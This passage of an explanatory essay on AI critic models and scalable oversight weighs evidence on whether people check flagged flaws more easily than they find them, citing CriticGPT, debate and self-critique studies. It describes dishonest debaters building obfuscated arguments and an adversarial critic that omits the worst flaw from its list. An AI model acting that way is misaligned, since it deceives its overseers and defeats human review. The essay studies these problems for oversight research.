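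Some of the mathematicians may not have appreciated the objection, but Inglis and colleagues think mathematicians have different standards of validity. Two people can agree that a step lacks a justification but disagree about whether the proof needed one, much as with the missing table in the particle physics paper.

Disagreement among mathematicians about whether an argument is a proof may be unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus about typical proofs. They also knew that colleagues might judge those two arguments differently.

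An objection that a step is unproved can be hard for an outsider to check. The mathematician William Thurston, whom Weber quotes, recalled learning as a graduate student that experts rely on many results without proving them, and that some of these results have no known written source. Searching the literature may therefore not settle such an objection, and it would be better to ask someone in the field, as Thurston did.

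### An AI checker on published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues' study gives the best figure here for how often objections of this type are right. Their AI checker examined 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR, three leading outlets for AI research. It looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer and ignored matters such as novelty and writing quality. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and 54% of the flagged mistakes concerned mathematics or formulas.

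To find out how many flags identified real mistakes, the researchers randomly chose 60 papers with at least one flag that the AI checker had marked as potentially substantive. They divided the papers among themselves and judged all 316 flags, including the minor ones. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 substantive. The AI checker had marked 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86.

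So about one flag in six was false, even though a second GPT-5 model had reviewed every flag to remove false ones. Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature* papers found a similar rate, which is a little surprising because Bianchi and colleagues left out subjective criticisms. But the studies used different models, papers and definitions, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

The 83.2% also depends on who judged the flags. The judges had built the AI checker, may have wanted it to succeed, and read its explanation along with each flag. They are also researchers in the same field as the papers, so less qualified people might have confirmed different flags. The study does not report how often two people agreed on whether a flag was real, although it mentions that the judges sometimes disagreed about which mistakes were substantive.

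The suggested corrections were less reliable than the flags. For 240 confirmed mistakes, the AI checker proposed 207 corrections and said the other 33 had no immediate fix. The researchers accepted 157 of the 207, or 75.8%. A corrected proof step therefore needs checking too, like a fix to a program.

The AI checker also missed many errors. When Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them, including 67% of the mathematical ones. It is unlikely to help much with obfuscated arguments, where something is wrong but nobody can point to the faulty step.

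Errors that undermine a paper's main claims may be even harder to locate. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models insert such errors into papers from a 2025 machine learning conference, then asked five models, some of which had also inserted errors, to find them. GPT-5 did best, but the ten passages it ranked as most likely to contain the error included it only 39.1% of the time, and the top three only 19.2%. Newer models may well do better. With results like these, a person checking the output would have to follow the reasoning in up to ten passages, most of them sound, and would still miss the error more than half the time.

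## The argument that checking is easier than finding

People who build critics usually defend them by arguing that a person can check a named flaw more easily than find it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI paper on critics, that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". Their co-author Jan Leike (2023) gave an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers. He imagined a language model writing a whole code base, too large for a person to review reliably. If a second model told him which input fails and which line to look at, he said, it would be "much easier for me to then go in and check".

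Leike sees this as a case of a general principle that evaluating something is easier than producing it. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He allows for exceptions, especially in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, applies a similar idea to training. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. Two flags from earlier, one on the library's percentage and one on the ecology models with low R-squared values, meet them to very different degrees:

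| Wei's condition | "20% should be 25%" | "These ecology models are too weak" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | No, a specialist found the values impressive |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, the checker needs comparable studies |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes, a program can recalculate percentages | No |
| The verdict closely tracks real quality | Yes | Only if the checker knows the field |
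| Answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Not needed here | Perhaps, by how far the models fall short |

Wei's law concerns how well AI learns, not how well people check claims. But if he is right, training will improve critics fastest at raising flags like the one about the percentage, which are not necessarily the most important.

Wei also gives examples where checking is no easier than finding. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher has an answer key or a programmer has good tests. A critic can likewise make a flag easier to check by including a reproducer or an exact quotation, which does some of the checker's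 work in advance.

The addition example also shows why checking a flag usually takes less work than checking the whole answer. Suppose a critic says that the 400th digit of the sum is wrong. The checker adds the two digits in that column and looks at the column to the right to see whether anything carries over. Nine times out of ten, the checker can stop after these two of the 900 columns, because the carry is in doubt only when the digits in the second column add up to exactly 9.

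The argument for critics therefore needs more than a general principle about evaluation. It has four premises:

1. The critic removes the search, so the checker no longer has to look for flaws.
2. Once a flaw has a location, evidence at that location settles whether it is real, for less than it would have cost to find.
3. A person who could not have found the flaw can still judge it correctly.
4. Judging the flags tells that person how good the work is.

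### Searching the list instead of the work

A critic that made no false claims would remove the search completely. Any real critic leaves the checker with a list in which some flags are real and others are not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a list has 100 flags and each takes ten minutes to check, or 1,000 minutes in total. If 85 flags are real, each confirmed flaw costs about 12 minutes. If only 11 are real, each costs about 91 minutes. In general:

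cost per confirmed flaw = cost of checking one flag / precision

The ten minutes and the 85% are close to the figures for scientists judging AI criticisms of papers. The 11% is the share of OSS-Scanner reports that the curl team accepted as vulnerabilities. Nobody has measured all of these figures on the same work.

McAleese and colleagues' paid reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one answer containing code, which gives a rough guide to how long it takes to find a flaw. If such a review turned up exactly one real flaw, a critic whose flags take ten minutes each to check would save time only if its precision was above 10/50, or 20%. The 85% list would save a lot of time, and the 11% list would be worse than having no critic. In practice, a review may find several flaws or none, and a critic may flag one that the reviewer would have missed even with a whole day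 to look. Spending 91 minutes to find a flaw like that can be worthwhile, especially if it is a security hole.

At low precision, the total checking time depends mostly on how long it takes to dismiss a false flag. With 11% precision, there are about eight false flags for each real one. If a real flag takes ten minutes to check and a false one takes two, perhaps because it names a function that doesn't exist, each confirmed flaw takes 26 minutes. If a false flag takes half an hour, which can easily happen when it claims that something is missing, each confirmed flaw takes more than four hours. At 85% precision, the same increase in time per false flag adds only about five minutes per confirmed flaw.

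Precision also depends on the work. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a formula for the precision of a flag that combines how often the work is wrong, how often critics catch an error and how often they object to something correct. Here is what it gives for an invented critic that catches 60% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, again at ten minutes per flag:

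| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Minutes per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% | 18 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 20% | 51 |
| 5 | 3 | 50 | 6% | 177 |

The critic is equally skilled in every row, but it could save a lot of time on a first draft and waste a lot of time on a manuscript that three experts have already corrected.

Sometimes a critic can't point to where the problem is, so the checker has to search for it. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at identifying what was wrong in written critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. People may likewise see at once that a photo shows a cat and not a dog, but struggle to explain how they know.

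### When local evidence is enough

Supporters of the argument often compare it to the P versus NP question in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that it can also solve quickly. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. For example, filling in a large sudoku may take many attempts, but checking a full grid only requires reading each row, column and box.

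Finding a bug resembles such a problem because a failing input is a short proof that the bug exists. Anyone with the input can run the program once and see it fail. There is usually no equally short proof that a program has no bug. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input at once, but someone has to write it and confirm that it proves the right thing.

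The comparison with P and NP is limited because those classes describe how a computer's running time grows as problems get larger, not how many minutes a person needs. Even if NP is larger than P, a person could still need a week to settle a typical objection to a physics paper. Saunders and colleagues also treat the comparison as an analogy, in which the person is a computer with limited power and the model is a computer with unlimited power.

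Local evidence is also less helpful when a flaw is spread over several places. Suppose one part of an online shop's program stores prices with tax included, and another adds tax at checkout. Each part does what its own comments describe, but customers pay tax twice. If the critic names both places, the checker can confirm the flag in a few minutes. If it names only the checkout, the checker will find a correct calculation there and may well dismiss the flag. If the flaw depends on forty places, the checker has to reread much of the program, which takes nearly as much work as finding the flaw. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can extend over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and that they did not study such bugs.

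Other flaws have a clear location but don't appear reliably. A commenter on John Wentworth's essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* recalls knowing exactly what some bugs were but being unable to write tests that confirmed the fixes.

The evidence may also need checking. During his talk, Leike agreed that if only a complicated test case can demonstrate a bug, the person might need another AI assistant to look for bugs in the test case. He thinks of this as a series of levels, with each assistant helping people to evaluate the next. Someone working unaided has only the first level and has to read the test case themselves.

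### Arguments with no faulty step to point to

The hardest cases for the second premise are arguments that are certainly wrong, although nobody can say where the error is. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes such arguments in debate, a method in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. A dishonest debater can support a false answer with a long chain of plausible steps. The honest debater knows that the chain must contain an error but can't find it.

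Arithmetic shows how someone can know that an argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal which numbers divide it. Suppose someone argues that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 4 divides it, none from 5 to 7 does, and none from 8 to 9 does. One of these steps must be false, and it takes only a moment to find that it is the second, because 7 divides 91. For a well-chosen number of 600 digits, a laptop can still calculate the remainder almost instantly, but finding a divisor may be beyond any computer in the world.

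In this example the remainder settles the question, so a checker doesn't need to find the faulty step. Most fields have no such test. An experienced engineer may be confident that a design won't work, yet be unable to find fault with any step of a 100-step argument that it will. If the critic picks one step to object to, the checker will probably find that the step is fine. After several such objections, the checker may reasonably conclude that the critic is raising false alarms, even though the critic was right that the design won't work.

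A critic can also make an obfuscated argument against correct work. The author then knows the objection must be wrong but can't show where the error is.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras claim to reduce the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then marks each estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with one of the claims. In the example with the 600-digit number, the estimator could give every range a small chance of containing a divisor. If the prover hasn't located the divisor either, it can't show that these estimates are wrong.

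An honest debater can provably win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only under certain assumptions. The main one is stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be true, and each is 99.9% certain, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right. At 99.99% certainty per step, the chance is 90%. Hardly anyone can tell 99.9% from 99.99% for a single step, so this argument isn't stable.

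The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, so it does not show that today's models would behave this way. The method also needs two AI models, so it doesn't help someone who works unaided. That person can still ask for a shorter argument instead of accepting one with 1,000 steps, but some true conclusions may not have a short argument.

### Judging a flaw one could not have found

People overlook flaws because they don't look in the right place or because they don't know enough to recognise what they see. A flag that gives a location helps much more with the first problem than with the second. For example, someone who never thought of trying an empty list will recognise the crash when it happens.

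McAleese and colleagues offer some evidence about which problem is more common. Their paid reviewers found fewer bugs than AI critics did. In the researchers' view, the most important reason was that the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and then the difficulty of the bugs. This is encouraging for the third premise, because a critic can make up for a short review. But a checker with the same gaps in knowledge may not be able to judge a flag about an unfamiliar library.

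The same researchers had people insert bugs into programs and write down what they had done, partly because they worried about "obscure claims". When those people later rated critiques of the same programs, they already knew about at least one real bug. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from this procedure, so OpenAI trained its critic mainly in a setting where the judge didn't have to rely on the third premise, at least for the inserted bug.

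A good demonstration can make up for missing knowledge. Suppose a critic writes that a website may create two accounts for the same name because it doesn't normalise Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters. Someone who has never heard of normalisation can't tell whether this is true. Now suppose the critic adds that a computer can store the "é" in "José" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and supplies both versions of the name. Anyone can paste them into the form and see two accounts for what looks like the same name.

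A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* makes the same point about security. A person who claims to have found a vulnerability but can't get others to follow the reasoning can prove it by attacking the system. This works for software and other things people can try out, but not for an objection to a study's choice of control group.

For such cases, Leike argues that people already evaluate experts they don't fully understand. Managers have to judge the work of everyone in a company. An audience member at his talk said he often hears physicists make claims about quantum gravity that he can't follow, and has learned to get two of them to argue with each other. But having to judge experts often doesn't make people good at it, and Leike said he didn't know whether society has any good way of telling which economic policies work.

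Checking some flags also leads back to the question they were supposed to help answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to stop climate change. An objection to the plan may depend on complicated economics, which may in turn depend on how much damage climate change will do. They also warn that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of poor work. In both cases the checker can understand every sentence of the flag and still not know whether to accept it.

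### What the flags leave out

Even a checker who judges every flag correctly may know very little about the whole work. Suppose two reports each receive three correct flags, and their authors fix all three flaws. If one report began with three flaws and the other with twelve, the first is now sound and the second still has nine. The checker reached the same verdicts on both, so those verdicts can't show which report is sound.

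Leike acknowledges this, saying that a person with an AI assistant could evaluate a code base they couldn't write, provided the assistant was perfect at finding all the bugs. One of Wei's examples has a similar gap. He writes that a team may need years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify whether it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but is unlikely to notice if changing a number in the web address lets anyone read a stranger's private messages.

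Running more critics helps only up to a point. Gutiérrez assumes that all critics of the same family share a blind spot that contains some of the errors, and calculates how many errors remain as the number of critics grows. In this invented example, a work has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and 20 of those are in the blind spot. Each critic independently catches 60% of the other 80 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims. Every error that at least one critic catches gets fixed.

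| Critics | Errors left | Correct claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 45 |
| 2 | 33 | 88 |
| 3 | 25 | 128 |
| 10 | 20 | 361 |

Going from three critics to ten removes five more errors and adds 233 false flags for someone to check. At least 20 errors remain however many critics there are. Gutiérrez writes that finding these errors takes something different, such as new evidence, other tools, human expertise or formal checks. His paper also shows how opinion has shifted on whether checking is easier than finding. In the introduction he still promises to explain why verification is "fundamentally easier than generation", but in a later section he states that it is not universally easier.

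People can estimate how many flaws a critic misses by inserting known flaws into the work it reviews. If the critic catches 15 of 20 inserted flaws, its recall on them is 75%. If it also names six real flaws that nobody inserted, the work probably had about eight, so the critic missed about two. The estimate is accurate only if the inserted flaws are as hard to catch as the natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that theirs were quite different from the errors models make by themselves. The estimate also doesn't cover kinds of flaws that nobody thought to insert.

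### Wentworth's objection and the replies

Wentworth's essay challenges the general claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He argues that people believe it because they have been thinking about NP problems, which are the problems whose solutions are easy to check. He says they have noticed only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy, which is a much less impressive claim.

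His counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is easy: a program that prints "hello" and ends is enough. But no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts. For example, a program could test the even numbers above 2 in order and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether it halts, we would have to know whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to determine since 1742.

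One commenter replied that nobody has to accept such a program. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one barely over that, you can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if you ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one you receive does, you can say "try again". Another commenter objected that Wentworth had left out the proof. In complexity theory, the person checking an answer to an NP problem also receives evidence for it, and can reject any answer whose evidence is too hard to follow.

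Both replies carry over to flags. Suppose a critic claims that this loop never ends:

```python
x = 7
while x != 0:
    x = x - 2
```

A checker who runs the program for an hour learns only that it doesn't end within an hour. They can return the flag and ask the critic for a reason. If the critic answers that x starts odd and stays odd when 2 is subtracted, so it can never be 0, the checker can confirm the flag in seconds.

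The rejoinder was that asking again fails against an adversary. When an honest programmer's code is doubtful, it tends to look doubtful, so the checker knows when to send it back. An adversary searches for a flawed program that looks fine, so the checker has to be right about everything the adversary might try. The same comment argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers under such a rule either, and that a reasonable chance of catching fraud is enough for many purposes.

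The defender of checking then turned from checking the work itself to checking a reported flaw in it. It is extremely hard to tell whether code is secure, because an attacker can hide a problem in one place while the people protecting the code have to watch everywhere. But it is quite easy in practice to verify a correct claim that code is insecure, and AI critics can supply such claims. The defender of checking asked for a counterexample, a vulnerability that is really hard to verify once somebody has pointed it out.

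The other side answered that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, because recognising one requires seeing that the claim is true. It also argued that juries are often unreliable even though lawyers point out the flaws in each other's arguments. A third person doubted that juries show much, since jurors may misunderstand or ignore the rules. The defender proposed measuring how much time and expertise it takes to verify different flaws. The defender had also looked at the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. This evidence is useful, but the contest programs are short, and problems in large systems may take much longer to explain.

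In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that most of the known differences between his views on AI and those of the researcher Paul Christiano come from Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify, which Wentworth doesn't share. He believes that most things in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid but didn't notice when he bought them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers can't see. A commenter had the opposite experience, and usually discovered clever features when learning more about popular products.

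If Wentworth is right that people overlook flaws in the things in his house, that partly supports using critics, because a critic's job is to tell people what they missed. But he also mentions a debate with Christiano about how bad single-hose portable air conditioners are. Someone had already pointed out that flaw, and the two still had a lot to argue about.

Another of his examples is closer to an obfuscated argument. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part is right. When it fails at launch, everybody knows that something was wrong, but the worker who made one of the connectors can't tell whether that connector was at fault. Finding out would be a large and expensive project.

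### Which premises each side needs

One commenter on the first essay thought that both sides could be right. Getting something right for all inputs is harder than getting it right for one, and picking out an important example is harder than confirming that it is important. Wentworth relies mainly on the first of these claims and the defender on the second. How much their disagreement matters depends on what someone wants to do with a critic:

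| Purpose | Is a cheap search needed? | Must a non-expert's verdict on a flag be right? | Must the flags show how good the work is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct some of the flaws in a draft | Yes, or the critic wastes time | Usually, though an author can undo a bad change | No |
| Choose the better of two answers for training | Yes, because there are so many answers | Yes, on average | Partly, since missed flaws must not favour one kind of answer |
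| Approve work that could do serious harm | No, an expensive check may be worth it | Yes | Yes |

Someone who wants help with a draft can accept everything Wentworth says and still use a critic. Wentworth only needs the fourth premise to fail where a missed flaw would be serious, so he doesn't have to show that flaws are hard to check once a critic has named them.

Leike hopes to use AI to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He argues that with good critics, people could accept research that has no flaw they could confirm once it was pointed out. This requires a critic that finds every such flaw, and people would still miss any flaw they couldn't confirm.

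If an adversary wrote the work, an honest critic may expose the trick, and the checker can then confirm it. But if the adversary is the critic, it can leave the most serious flaw off its list, and the checker will have no claim about that flaw to check.

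## What experiments with human checkers have measured

The claim that checking a named flaw is easier than finding it can mean that people do it faster or that they get it right more often, and researchers can measure both. Papers on critics also cite evidence that AI models are often more accurate at judging answers than at producing them. Any of these three claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

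In a hypothetical experiment, 100 programmers each search a program for a bug for 40 minutes, and 30 find it. Another 100 receive a flag describing the bug, and after five minutes 60 of them say it is real. Checking took an eighth as long as searching, but about 50 of the checkers would have said yes if they had all tossed coins. To learn whether people can tell true flags from false ones, the researchers also have to show some programmers a convincing flag about a bug that doesn't exist. If 60% of those programmers also say yes, the checkers' answers give no information about whether a flag is true.

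### Flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues paid contractors to look for flaws in short summaries. Each summary answered a question about a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some contractors worked alone, while others also saw up to eight possible flaws flagged by a critique model, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, sometimes deliberately hiding a flaw.

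With the critic's help, contractors reported about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Reports of minor flaws and missing details increased most, but reports of serious flaws also increased.

These extra reports are only useful if the flaws are real. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who had hidden flaws in their own summaries to judge what the other contractors had reported:

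| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. If 0.62 valid flaws per summary make up 73% of the reports, there were 0.85 reports per summary, including 0.23 invalid ones. Contractors with the critic were about as reliable as those without it, but they reported more valid flaws and about 70% more invalid ones.

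This is the experiment's closest measure of how well people check flags. The figures combine the flags that contractors adopted with the flaws they found themselves, so we can't tell how many of the critic's false flags they ignored. When contractors missed the hidden flaw, the critic may have missed it too, or they may have ignored a correct flag. The judges were certain only about the flaw they had hidden. For everything else they relied on their own opinion, and some may have been reluctant to admit a mistake they hadn't intended.

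The contractors also had some help. They saw the model's score for how helpful each flag was likely to be, with the highest-scoring flags listed first. Someone who adopted only the top flags would have been relying on a second AI assessment.

### How the contractors judged flags

Saunders and colleagues collected almost 47,000 human verdicts on flags to train the model that produced these scores. A contractor saw the text, the question, a summary and 8 to 16 flags, and decided whether each flag was helpful. One summary contained the phrase "foremost principals". The contractor accepted three flags that corrected the word to "principles" and rejected two that would have added an "l" or an "a". All five flags were about a real mistake, so the contractor was judging the correction as well as the flaw.

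Another summary described measures against the coronavirus. A contractor accepted a flag saying that the article didn't claim a Navy hospital ship was moving people away from hotspots. They rejected another that said only "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", without identifying the inaccurate statement. Both verdicts are sensible, but a "no" can mean that a flag is false, is vague or suggests a bad correction, so the 47,000 verdicts can't show how well people recognise hallucinated flaws.

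There was also no answer key for these verdicts. Saunders and colleagues found that two people who compared the same pair of critiques preferred the same one about 75% of the time, which was no higher than the agreement rate for summaries. If critiques were much easier to judge than the work itself, we might expect people to agree about them more often. But choosing the more helpful of two critiques is partly a matter of taste, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that critiques are much easier to judge.

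### Time spent on each summary

An early version of the experiment gives the best evidence about speed. Saunders and colleagues compared contractors who saw no flags, four flags or eight flags. The last column divides the time by the number of reported flaws:

| Flags shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported | Minutes per reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
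| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

Contractors who had eight flags to read took no longer than those who had none, and they reported almost twice as many flaws. This is consistent with people checking flaws faster than they find them. But clicking on a flag is quicker than writing one, so contractors with flags would have saved time even without checking them. Contractors were also told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so those with flags may have read less of it.

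Showing people where to look helped a little more. Contractors saved just under a minute when they could click a flag to highlight relevant quotations, but they didn't report more flaws. A simple program that highlighted the longest stretch of words shared by the flag and the text saved almost as much time. This kind of highlighting is easy when the critic quotes the work exactly.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried a different task, in which people chose the better of two answers. Critiques helped people choose faster. Critiques written by people also made their choices more accurate, measured against the combined judgement of five people, but the improvement from critiques written by a model was too small to distinguish from chance.

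The researchers warn that the summaries were easy for people to judge. Contractors needed ten minutes at most, so the critic could save them little time, and the results may not carry over to harder work. The critic had also learned from flaws that the same group of contractors had written down, so it was unlikely to raise a flaw that none of them would have thought of. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people can judge a flaw they could never have found.

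Saunders and colleagues also tested models on artificial tasks, such as adding numbers and sorting words alphabetically, and used a program to do the evaluating. They chose tasks in which a critique is easier to evaluate than an answer, so the results can't be evidence that critiques are easier to check.

### Contractors reviewing code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied a harder task by having contractors review Python code written by ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience. Some wrote their own critiques, while others started with a draft from CriticGPT and could delete, edit or add comments. Those with a draft more often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it than edited one or added their own. The median time per critique was about 50 minutes, but this figure combines both groups, so we can't tell from it whether a draft saved time.

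Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. Critiques that a person had edited contained hallucinated flaws and nitpicks less often than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more often than critiques written by people working alone. So the contractors who did the editing removed some of these and left others in.

The ratings don't show how many fake problems the contractors removed, because raters recorded only whether a critique contained at least one. Suppose CriticGPT's draft contains three fake problems and a contractor deletes two of them. The final critique gets the same rating as if the contractor had deleted nothing.

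People who edited CriticGPT's critiques didn't make them more comprehensive. On programs with bugs that somebody had already noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. They preferred the edited critiques to human ones 60.4% of the time, and the two figures' uncertainty ranges overlap. The main benefit of the editing was therefore fewer false reports of problems.

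### What a known bug does for the raters

Contractors who rated critiques usually had a description of one real bug in the code. To decide whether a critique mentioned that bug, they only had to compare the critique with the description. They agreed on this question more than on any other, including whether the critique contained nitpicks or missed serious problems.

McAleese and colleagues also looked at ordinary ChatGPT answers that had received low ratings, which had no such description. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques of these answers was better. Some of the disagreement may have been about style, but it fits with the finding that 45 scientists judging criticisms of papers often disagreed when one of them had rejected a criticism.

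One of CriticGPT's sample critiques shows how hard it can be to judge an objection without a known bug to compare it with. The critique is of a short program that encrypts a message with the Python library `pycryptodome`. CriticGPT correctly objected that the program threw away the authentication tag, a piece of data that reveals whether someone has altered the encrypted message. A programmer can confirm this by reading the few lines that encrypt and decrypt. CriticGPT also objected that the program imported the library as `Crypto` instead of its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`, and so risked a clash with the outdated library `pycrypto`.

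McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in this critique describes a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify it. The most likely candidate is the objection to the name. `pycryptodome` installs as `Crypto`, and a separate package with the same code uses the name `Cryptodome`. However, the two libraries can interfere with each other if someone installs both. A rater with five years of Python experience who had never used this library could easily accept or reject the whole objection, and either verdict would be partly wrong.

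The experiment therefore does not show how often raters were right about flags other than the known bug. All the figures for hallucinated flaws depend on the raters' judgements of these flags. CriticGPT hallucinated more than the figures suggest if raters accepted false flags that sounded plausible, and less if they rejected true flags they didn't understand.

### Second looks at "flawless" answers

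McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors reviewed answers again without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

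The 6% apparently covers answers rated flawless in general, while the 24% covers only those that CriticGPT had flagged, so the fourfold difference may not mean that the flags helped people notice serious flaws. Suppose 1,000 answers rated flawless include 60 that any second reviewer would mark down. If a critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, reviewers will mark down 24% of the flagged answers even if they never read the flags. The critic would still be useful for choosing which answers to review again, but the figures wouldn't show that anyone had checked a flag correctly.

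The actual difference could come from this kind of selection, from flags that drew attention to real flaws, or from flags that persuaded people to accept flaws that weren't there. Nobody independently established which of the reviewers' decisions were right. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer didn't confirm a serious problem, so the flag could have been false or only a nitpick.

One of the experiments had an answer key. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems. One solution in each pair had passed a set of tests and the other had failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Seeing one AI critique of each solution didn't make them significantly more accurate.

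The researchers suspect the critic couldn't spot the bugs. To find problems that were hard enough, they had let ChatGPT make many attempts at each one, while the critic got only one. This result is therefore better evidence about the critic than about people's ability to check its flags. The ban on running code also removed the method programmers would normally use to settle such a question.

### Critiques of critiques

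*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that if a critique is easier to judge than the original work, a critique of that critique may be easier still. The participants were 32 university graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. They were given multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions in each of five subjects.

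Some participants answered a question alone and explained their reasoning. Another participant then read two such answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the next level, a participant read two answers and two critiques before choosing. The table gives the share of correct choices and the average time at each level. The last column shows the result when five people answer alone and the most common answer wins, which takes about the same total effort as two answers, two critiques and a final judgement.

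| Subject | Answering alone | After two answers | After two answers and two critiques | Vote of five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49%, 18.4 min | 58%, 17.0 min | 61%, 15.8 min | 56% |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 17.8 min | 79%, 13.9 min | 84%, 10.3 min | 80% |
| Mathematics | 66%, 14.6 min | 83%, 14.6 min | 91%, 15.5 min | 82% |
| Figure puzzles | 65%, 16.7 min | 75%, 16.0 min | 80%, 15.0 min | 78% |
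| Civil service exam | 70%, 16.3 min | 84%, 15.5 min | 86%, 12.6 min | 84% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but much of the improvement came from having more people work on each question. In mathematics, the person who read the critiques scored nine percentage points higher than a vote among five people. In the figure puzzles, the difference was less than two points, or one question out of 64. In Chinese reading, a vote among people who had each read two answers did exactly as well as someone who had also read critiques.

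In mathematics, participants who read the reasoning behind two answers reached 83% accuracy. Accepting the answer when both agreed and picking one at random when they differed gave 66%, so participants could apparently recognise the better argument quite often.

On average, judging critiques took 42% less time than answering alone in Chinese reading, but slightly more time in mathematics. These times exclude the work of writing the earlier answers and critiques. A mathematics question took one person about 15 minutes to answer alone, but two answers, two critiques and a final judgement took about 74 minutes altogether. If an AI model does the earlier work, this may not matter much, because a person only has to make the final judgement.

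Wen and colleagues conclude that critiquing a critique can be easier than critiquing the original answer. But their participants answered the same multiple-choice question at every level, and never had to decide whether a particular criticism was correct. Someone could choose the right answer after misunderstanding both critiques, or find a real mistake in a critique and still choose the wrong answer. The experiment shows that reading other people's reasoning helps people answer exam questions, which is encouraging for critique models, but it doesn't show how reliably people check individual criticisms.

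### The same exams with AI answers

Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI answers and critiques and with harder questions. They used two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, both far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The first column of results gives the accuracy of the model's own answers, and the others give people's accuracy:

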